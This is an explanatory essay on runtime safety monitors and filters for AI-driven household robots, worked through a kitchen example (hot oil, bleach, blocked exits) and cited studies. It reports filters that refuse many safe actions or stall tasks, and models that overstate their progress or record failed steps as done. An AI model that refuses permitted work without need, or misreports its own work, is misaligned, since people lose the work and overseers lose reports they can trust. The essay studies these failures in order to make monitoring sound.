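At 450 seconds the oil is at about 317 °C, but nothing is burning. A monitor that checks only for fire doesn't raise an alarm until 570 seconds, two minutes too late. Checking whether the robot's next action would start a fire doesn't help either, because picking up potatoes wouldn't start one.

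The deadline depends on k, the rate at which the pan loses heat. If k is 1 W/K instead of 2, the oil ignites after 416 seconds and the robot must turn back by 296 seconds. A robot relying on the 450-second deadline would still be in the cellar when the fire started. A sensor alarm set to go off at 250 °C would come early enough in both cases, with 142 seconds to spare if k is 2 and 35 seconds if k is 1.

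Some models can roughly locate the last useful moment to intervene in accidents that unfold quickly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models 287 generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long and based on hospital injury reports, and asked for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos. A real monitor has a harder task, because it must recognise the moment before it has passed.

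### Working backwards from the accident

Reachability analysis, a method from control engineering, finds every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. The designer marks the failure states, such as those in which the oil is burning. The calculation then marks every state from which all available actions lead to marked states, and repeats this until it finds no more. A monitor can leave the robot alone until its next action would lead to a marked state.

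The margin of a state measures how far it is from failure, and is negative in a failure state. The safety value V(s) is the best achievable worst margin. Each course of action from s has a lowest margin somewhere along the way, and V(s) is the highest of these lowest margins. It satisfies

V(s) = min( margin(s), maxₐ V(s′) ),

where s′ = M(s, a) is the state that action a produces. The formula takes a minimum because the worst moment may be the present one, and a maximum because the robot can choose its best action. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

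A small version of the kitchen can be worked out by hand. Let the margin be the number of whole minutes the oil can keep heating without igniting. It falls by one each minute while the burner is on, and −1 means the oil is burning. In each minute the robot can move one minute closer to the stove, move one minute further away, or stay where it is. At the stove it can switch the burner off immediately, and the margin then stops falling. These are the values of V while the burner is on:

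| Distance from stove | Margin 3 | Margin 2 | Margin 1 | Margin 0 | Burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the stove | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 minutes | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The "Burning" column is −1 throughout. In the top row, the robot can switch the burner off and keep the remaining margin. The other cells follow from these. If the robot is one minute away with a margin of 2, its best action is to walk to the stove, where V will be 1, so V = min(2, 1) = 1. If its margin is 0 instead, every action leads to burning oil, so V = min(0, −1) = −1.

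In six of the 16 cells where nothing is burning, the robot can no longer prevent the fire. Suppose it is two minutes away with a margin of 3. If it walks a minute further away, the margin will still be 2, so a check for present danger allows the move. But V will be −1, so a monitor using the table blocks the move. The robot may stay where it is for one minute, which leaves V at 0, but not for two.

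This method suits a state tracker because the tracker's record has few possible values. The kitchen record had 64. Adding 60 levels of oil temperature and 20 robot positions would still give fewer than 80,000 states, which a computer can work through quickly. But the number grows rapidly with more variables, and a table covering every possible camera image would be infeasible.

### Latent safety filters

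Some dangers are also hard to describe with rules, such as sweets sliding out of a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed latent safety filters, which learn the calculation from images:

1. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
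2. A classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed supplies the margin.
3. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, estimates V inside the world model. It also learns a fallback policy, a set of actions meant to keep V as high as possible.
4. When the robot proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V there is above a small threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

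In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the problem only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 18 (36%) to 10 (20%) and raised safe completions from 64% to 80%. These counts are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A competing filter with a strict risk threshold still had failures in 22% of its runs and left the task unfinished in 70%.

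The researchers also tested a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained one controller to lift the bag by its closed end, and it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in total over 15 runs with the filter and one over 15 runs without it.

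The filter was trained on red Skittles bags and also worked with other colours. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one M&M's bag, the fallback policy took over before the spill but couldn't prevent it.

These movements last seconds, and the training method makes it hard to look much further ahead. To make the learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a modified recursion:

V(s) = (1 − γ) margin(s) + γ min( margin(s), maxₐ V(s′) ),

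where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the margin is 1 before a failure and −1 afterwards. If failure is unavoidable in n steps, V is 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative only while γⁿ is more than one half. With γ = 0.99, for example, that covers 68 steps, or about 4.5 seconds at the Skittles robot's 15 steps per second. A threshold above zero extends this somewhat. For V to be negative 120 seconds before the oil ignites, γ would have to be above about 0.9996. A filter with longer steps could look further ahead, but these experiments didn't test one on a household plan.

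### When the world model predicts a false escape

If the world model is wrong, V can be wrong too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a particular danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen there, the car in its predicted images jumped to a safe place. The recursion makes such errors worse because it selects the action with the best predicted outcome, even if that prediction is wrong.

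Their repair, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. If the networks disagree too much, the filter treats the situation as unfamiliar and counts it as a failure, so the robot tries to avoid it. The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated attempts to remove the middle block from a stack of three:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
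| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The repair prevented more failures, but it took control far more often and left more tasks unfinished.

The networks can also agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car over a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle.

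Their own filter measures the world model's errors directly. After each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the new image. It then uses the lowest V within a distance q of the next predicted state ẑ:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

The distance q tends to grow, up to a fixed limit, when the predictions have been poor and to shrink when they have been good. In a simulated test, an arm had to carry a globe past a vase. The plain latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new filter intervened in time. On a real arm with delayed camera images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in the vase task, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the robot often stalled because the filter kept treating the scene as unfamiliar.

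This correction works only when the robot can compare a prediction with what happens. In the cellar it cannot see the pan, so a wrong forecast of the oil's temperature would not make the filter more cautious.

### Safe actions that a filter refuses

Learned filters also refuse many safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a study from November 2026, measured how much of this caution comes from the information a filter receives. In a simulated maze, a planner steered a ball to a goal past a randomly placed block, and the filter braked the ball whenever it refused an action. The researchers set three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

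| Source of the filter's information | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 72% | 48% |
| World model | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The ordinary world model learned to predict the ball's movements, but its latent state contained almost no information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter using the ordinary world model distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate network distinguished them in 86%.

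A filter that can't tell a safe scene from a dangerous one can avoid the danger only by refusing both, like a state tracker that lacks a variable. The results come from a single maze, so the separate network's advantage may differ elsewhere.

Missing information also made a filter overcautious on a real robot arm. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either filled with rice or empty. They calibrated two filters, one that used only camera images and one that also used a touch sensor. Both allowed a spill in 14% of the runs with a filled bottle, but the camera-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless runs with an empty bottle, compared with 40% for the filter that also used touch.

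### Choosing a response

A monitor can block an action, reorder the plan, add a protective step, ask a person or stop the robot. The kitchen plan needs different changes for different dangers:

| Danger | Reorder the steps | Add a step | Leave out a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended oil | fetch the vegetables before lighting the burner | switch the burner off before going to the cellar | skip the cellar trip |
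| Bleach and descaler | doesn't help, since either order releases gas | rinse the bucket between them | skip the descaler |
| Blocked exits | doesn't help | move the first box away before placing the second | skip the second box |

Unless the burner is already off, the plan also needs a final step that switches it off or hands the stove over to a person.

*Blocking and trying again*, as SafePred does, is the simplest response. *OSGuard* (2026) tests a similar loop in which a computer-operating agent proposes each new action from the same state. This would work for the descaler, because a bucket of bleach doesn't become more dangerous while the planner tries again. But oil on a lit burner keeps heating, and if each attempt took 20 seconds, five attempts would use up 100 of the 450 seconds.

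Changes take less time when the monitor makes them early. Moving the cellar trip forward in the plan adds almost no time, and switching the burner off before leaving takes a few seconds. Turning back from the cellar takes about two minutes each way, and after 450 seconds it no longer prevents the fire. When a whole plan is available, the monitor should therefore check it in advance, even if a runtime filter could catch the danger later.

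*Asking a person* requires a deadline and a default action. If the robot messages its owner 300 seconds after lighting the burner, it can wait at most 150 seconds for a reply before turning back. It would do better to start walking back while it waits.

A person may also ignore a warning. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a model that advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, failures fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The adviser received the correct steering action in its prompt, so an adviser that had to work out that action itself could do worse.

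People can also specify what to avoid before the robot starts. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user give the filter a picture of an unwanted outcome, such as objects swept into a particular part of a table. Without retraining, the filter then tries to keep the scene from becoming too similar to the picture. This might work for a blocked door, but not for a danger that a camera can't see.

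### When stopping makes things worse

Standing still is also an action, so a monitor should check its consequences. Suppose the robot is one minute from the stove and the oil's margin is 1. The table gives V = 0, so the robot can still prevent the fire by walking to the stove. If the monitor stops it for a minute, V falls to −1 and the oil will catch fire.

Stopping can also be dangerous when the robot is holding something hot. If a child runs towards a robot that is carrying a pan of hot oil, freezing could leave the pan within the child's reach. The robot may need to move the pan away or set it down somewhere safe.

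Kim and colleagues tested a case of this kind with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan to keep the wax from overheating. The filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials when it had only an ordinary camera, but succeeded every time when it also had a thermal camera.

The camera-only filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy had not learned to lift the pan. Training with thermal images taught another version to do so, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. However, it intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the version that had a thermal camera during the trials.

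A test can make stopping seem safer than it is. In Pandya and colleagues' driving simulation, a monitor that stopped the car had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before a crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

Adding a recovery policy to that monitor did little to increase the share of cars that reached the goal safely. The monitor had learned to recognise only actions that led immediately to a crash, so its alarms came too late for the car to recover. The researchers' system jointly learned when to intervene and how to recover, and had the highest success rate. When it did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a controller that had the exact positions of everything.

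A fallback action must also be possible in the robot's current state. If the robot is carrying a crate of vegetables, it has to put it down before it can turn the burner knob. The monitor should include the time needed to put down the crate in the 120 seconds, or the robot will turn back too late.

### How costly should an intervention be?

The computing delay can be small. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the plain latent filter. Their robot made 15 decisions per second, which left 67 milliseconds for each. Forecasts from a large language model take longer and use many more tokens. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters during a long trip to the cellar, but could be too long if a vase is already tipping.

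Unfinished tasks are often the larger cost, although Cao and Bansal point out that a robot can usually resume a task, whereas it can't undo a failure. One way to weigh these costs is to let p be the probability of harm without an intervention, L the loss if the harm occurs, and c the cost of preventing it. Intervening is worthwhile if

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

Suppose turning back takes four minutes, and the owner would give up 1,000 hours to avoid a kitchen fire. The robot should turn back if the chance of a fire is above 4/60,000, or one in 15,000. If the danger is a rice spill that takes ten minutes to clean up, it should turn back only if the chance of a spill is above 40%. A monitor that used the same probability threshold for both would either allow too many fires or interrupt too many harmless pours.

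Low thresholds are hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a trip the monitor allows has less than a one-in-15,000 chance of causing a fire, researchers would need about 45,000 such trips with no fires. By comparison, Seo and colleagues' block test had 1,000 runs.

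## What if the monitor's picture of the room is wrong?

A monitor can apply the right rules and still approve a dangerous step if its facts about the room are wrong. If its record lists the bucket as clean when there is bleach inside, the rule against mixing bleach with acid won't stop the robot from pouring in the acidic descaler. One remedy is to record what is uncertain and require a measurement before any step the robot can't undo. In 21,000 simulated missions with error-free sensors, a lunar robot with this requirement never took a hazardous irreversible action. But the proof behind that result relies on assumptions that often fail in a home.

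### How each method inherits the error

A whole-plan judge or a state tracker has information about bleach in an unlabelled bucket only if the robot poured it there. If a resident poured it, these methods have no more information than a step filter given an image of clear liquid.

When a burner knob is out of view, the tracker keeps the last value it recorded. If the resident lights the burner after the robot last saw the knob, the record still lists the burner as off. A simulator that starts from this record will predict cold oil, however accurate its heat equation is.

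A person can also push a box in front of a door. The tracker's graph still has a path through that door, so the monitor may let the robot block the other door.

Finally, a step can fail even though the robot reports it as done. If no water comes out of the tap when the robot tries to rinse a bucket of bleach, the bleach is still there. But a whole-plan judge evaluates "rinse the bucket" as if the rinse will work, and a tracker that applies the listed effects of rinsing removes the bleach from its record. A world model that predicts from this record can be wrong even if it has learned how bleach reacts.

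*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and concludes that rule-based checks can give strong guarantees, but only when the rules, the estimated state and the physical assumptions all match the task. An error in the estimated state can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that an early mistake may stay dormant until a later action on the same object causes a failure.

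### Several possible rooms

A belief state describes every room that is consistent with the available information, instead of a single world state. In its simplest form it is a set. If the bucket may hold bleach or water and the burner may be on or off, the set contains four possible rooms. The monitor applies each step to every room in the set. If the step can fail, it keeps both outcomes, and after a measurement it removes the rooms that don't fit. A step a passes only if it is harmless in all the remaining rooms:

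M(s, a) ∉ H for every s in the belief state.

This test is strict, because one far-fetched possibility is enough to block a step. The monitor can instead give each room a probability and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(room | measurement) = P(measurement | room) × P(room) / P(measurement).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bucket holds bleach and a 90% chance that it holds water. A picture of clear liquid is equally likely in both cases, so the chance of bleach stays at 10% however many pictures there are. But if a pH probe that is right 98% of the time gives a neutral reading, the chance of bleach falls to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.882), or about 0.2%.

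Whether another look is worthwhile depends on the source of the uncertainty. Walking round the table can show whether the knob is on or a box is at the door. But more pictures can't identify a clear liquid, and no measurement made now can show whether the resident will move the box in five minutes.

### Pour, look or rinse?

The robot is about to pour descaler into the bucket, with the same 10% chance of bleach. Assume that the owner would give up 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, to avoid the gas. A look with the camera takes a few seconds. A probe reading takes one minute and is wrong 2% of the time. A rinse takes five minutes and fails to remove the bleach 1% of the time. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison:

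| Choice | Chance of gas | Expected cost, including time |
|---|---|---|
| Pour at once | 10% | 6,000 minutes |
| Look with the camera, then pour | 10% | 6,000 minutes |
| Test, and rinse only if the probe indicates bleach | 0.3% | 180 minutes |
| Rinse, then pour | 0.1% | 65 minutes |
| Rinse, then test, and repeat both if the probe indicates bleach | 0.002% | 7 minutes |

Rinsing the bucket is better than testing it because rinsing makes it safe whichever liquid is inside. Testing afterwards is still worth the extra minute because it catches most failed rinses. The robot also needs a safe place to empty the bucket, since if there is acidic drain cleaner in the sink, rinsing only moves the reaction there.

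If p is the chance of bleach, the expected loss is 5 + 600p minutes for rinsing and 60,000p minutes for pouring at once. Pouring at once is better only if p is below about one in 12,000. A household robot could rarely be that certain about a bucket that other people use.

### A lunar robot that must measure first

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a system for robots that maintain a base on the Moon. A language model writes the plans, and a separate program decides which actions the robot may carry out. In one mission, a power module has failed and the spare in the inventory doesn't work. The robot can take a working module from another unit, but if that unit is live, removing the module ruins its connector. The robot needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive.

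The program keeps a list of facts, each marked true, false or undecided. It starts with a few trusted facts, such as the locations of the equipment. After that, only measurements can change an entry, not the planner's statements or the inventory. If a measurement after an action is inconclusive, the facts that the action was meant to change become undecided, even if they were marked true or false before.

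The program applies different rules to two kinds of action:

- A *reversible* action may go ahead unless one of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An *irreversible* action may go ahead only if every precondition is known to be true.

When the planner proposes an irreversible action whose preconditions have been neither confirmed nor ruled out, the program looks for the set of measurements that would settle them in time and uses the fewest resources.

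Huang and colleagues prove that the robot never starts an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The trusted starting facts are true.
- Each action changes only the things listed as its effects.
- Anything else that can change is equipment that reports its own state just before every action, and nothing changes between the report and the action.
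- Every conclusive measurement is correct.

The list is correct at the start, and only correct measurements change it, so any fact marked true is true. If a planner wrongly believes that Earth has given permission, that belief can waste time, but it can't release the action because it never enters the list.

The 21,000 simulated missions included some in which every inventory entry was false, and some in which the researchers sabotaged every plan that contained an irreversible action. The theorem implies that no hazardous irreversible actions will occur if the sensors are error-free, so these trials mainly confirm that the program works as designed. They also measure what the strict rule prevents. When the preconditions of irreversible actions needed only to be "not known false", about 7% of the missions included a hazardous irreversible action. In most of those cases, the robot had never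 checked the precondition that turned out to be false.

The tests with a real language model are more informative. In 58 runs in a detailed rover simulation, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more. The program withheld all 23. Under the looser rule, the robot carried out all 21 such actions in 36 runs, and eight were hazardous. Six times it delivered cargo to a stand that was already occupied, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't retrieve it.

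Staying safe took little extra time. In 17 of 19 cases, the necessary measurement was a single reading of a serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds. A rule that required verified preconditions for every action was equally safe but slower. Its median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times for the mixed rule.

Of the rover's 5,537 sensor readings, 40 (0.72%) were wrong. In further trials with random errors in up to 2% of readings, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 missions. With errors in 10% of readings, there were four hazardous actions in 1,000 missions. But these errors were independent of each other, whereas a smear on a lens could cause the same error in every picture. Huang and colleagues leave such correlated errors for future work.

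### Which assumptions fail in a home?

The rule works well for the descaler. Pouring descaler is irreversible, so the robot would first need a measurement showing that the bucket contains no bleach. A report from the planner that the bucket was rinsed wouldn't be enough. As with any tracker, this check works only if somebody has listed the absence of bleach as a precondition.

*People change things without reporting it.* Breakers on the lunar base report their own state, but a box in a doorway doesn't. Suppose someone moves things near a door about once every eight hours, at random. The chance that the robot's last observation is out of date after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/480), which is 0.2% after one minute and 12% after an hour. A household version should mark old facts as undecided again and have the robot look just before it acts.

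*Reversible actions can do harm.* The model assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition stops and changes nothing. But a household robot that reaches for a missing cup may knock over a bottle. Even in the lunar tests, the robot dropped items in 10 of 196 pick-and-place actions, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

*Some processes continue by themselves.* The oil keeps heating while the robot is away in the cellar, so the designer would have to treat any trip that lasts beyond the point of no return as irreversible, even though the robot can walk back.

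A household robot would get many of its facts from a vision-language model that interprets camera images, and those interpretations can be wrong. The theorem's conclusions are only as reliable as the interpretations.

### How well do models keep track of changes?

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos of a ball hidden under one of three identical cups, which then swap places. The task resembles tracking which of several identical buckets holds bleach. Models that answered without reasoning first scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 96% of the time after five swaps, but only 34% after sixteen. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell only from 84% to 78%.

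Ye and colleagues then modified a much smaller model so that it carries its latest result forward through the video. After training on videos with at most eight cup swaps, it scored 91% on videos with sixteen. A model can therefore track objects through long sequences, but this one lost details of earlier moments. For a household monitor, those details could include where the bleach came from.

Other changes are hard for models to follow even in full view. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested whether 112 models could tell if a quantity, such as volume, stayed the same through a visible change, and found that they consistently failed to combine information over time.

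Models also misjudge the results of their own actions. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight current models each carry out 100 simulated household tasks while reporting their progress. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work without an error message. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

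In one run, the robot dropped a piece of bread. The model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor. In another, the robot dropped a mop, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. Yang and colleagues caused these failures deliberately, so the results don't show how often they would occur in a home. The models' confidence was usually too high, but it distinguished correct from incorrect reports better than chance, so a monitor could look again when confidence is low.

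### Failed steps in long tasks

Failed steps are common in long tasks. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot control model succeeded at 80% of individual subtasks. If failures were independent, it would complete a task of H subtasks with probability 0.8^H, or about 33% for five subtasks. The full system completed 53.8% of tasks with two to four subtasks and 34.3% of those with five or more, slightly better than the formula predicts. Of its 53 failures, one came from planning, and most of the others happened while the robot was handling objects.

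*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of pick-and-place tasks, found a steeper decline. A control model that received the whole instruction completed 85.4% of tasks with one object placement, 26.9% with two and none with five. Multiplying 85.4% by itself gives 73%, so repeated handling errors can't explain the drop to 26.9%. The model evidently also had trouble with multi-part instructions. Giving it one placement at a time and checking each from a picture raised success to 58.4% for two placements and 8.3% for five.

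Leaving a chore unfinished is often harmless, but if the monitor records the failure as a success, a later step can become dangerous. In *VLM-DEWM* (2026), when an object slipped from the gripper, models without memory consistently treated the placement as successful and carried on.

*LADDER* also measured how well models recognise finished and unfinished placements in pictures. GPT-6 Astra recognised 71.1% of the finished ones and 86.4% of the unfinished ones. Suppose it checked rinses equally well and that 80% of rinses worked. When it reported a rinse as done, the chance that the rinse had failed would be

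0.2 × 0.136 / (0.2 × 0.136 + 0.8 × 0.711) ≈ 4.6%.

A plan that depended on five such reports would have about a 21% chance of relying on at least one false one. Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised 96.6% of the unfinished placements, which would reduce the chance that a report is false from 4.6% to 1.4%. But it also classified 41% of the finished placements as unfinished, so the robot would repeat many rinses that had worked.

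### Do the planner and the monitor make the same mistakes?

A second model helps only if it is right when the planner is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the planner overlooks the bleach 10% of the time and the monitor 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook it only 0.5% of the time. If the monitor's errors all occur when the planner is also wrong, the figure is 5%, and the monitor misses half of the planner's mistakes.

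Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false statements. By one measure based on the models' internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the bucket example, switching to a different family would reduce the shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the monitor's own error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 1.9%. The tests didn't involve robots, but they suggest that buying the monitor from another company is a weak safeguard by itself. A more accurate monitor isn't a complete solution either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are wrong.

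Even if the two programs work differently, sharing a camera can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) used vision-language models to check whether two pictures showed the same place, a task that helps robots find their way. Of the false matches that the models accepted, 99% had also passed conventional image checks. Some overlap would occur by chance if the conventional checks accepted many false matches, but the result suggests that some pictures mislead both methods.

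The backup plan can also fail if it relies on the same sensor as the monitor. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the fallback. If a dirty lens hides the box at the back door, the monitor may let the robot block the front door while still counting on the back door as the way out.

The planner's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a monitor that receives only pictures from before, during and after an action, without the planner's command or the task history, so it can't count an action as successful just because the planner intended it. But it also has no record of the bleach. It might be better to give the monitor the past measurements but withhold the planner's conclusions.

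A different kind of sensor is a more independent check than a second model given the same picture. A pH probe may fail because its tip is dirty, but it doesn't rely on the liquid's appearance, as a camera does. If the planner missed bleach 10% of the time and the probe independently missed it 2% of the time, both would miss it 0.2% of the time.
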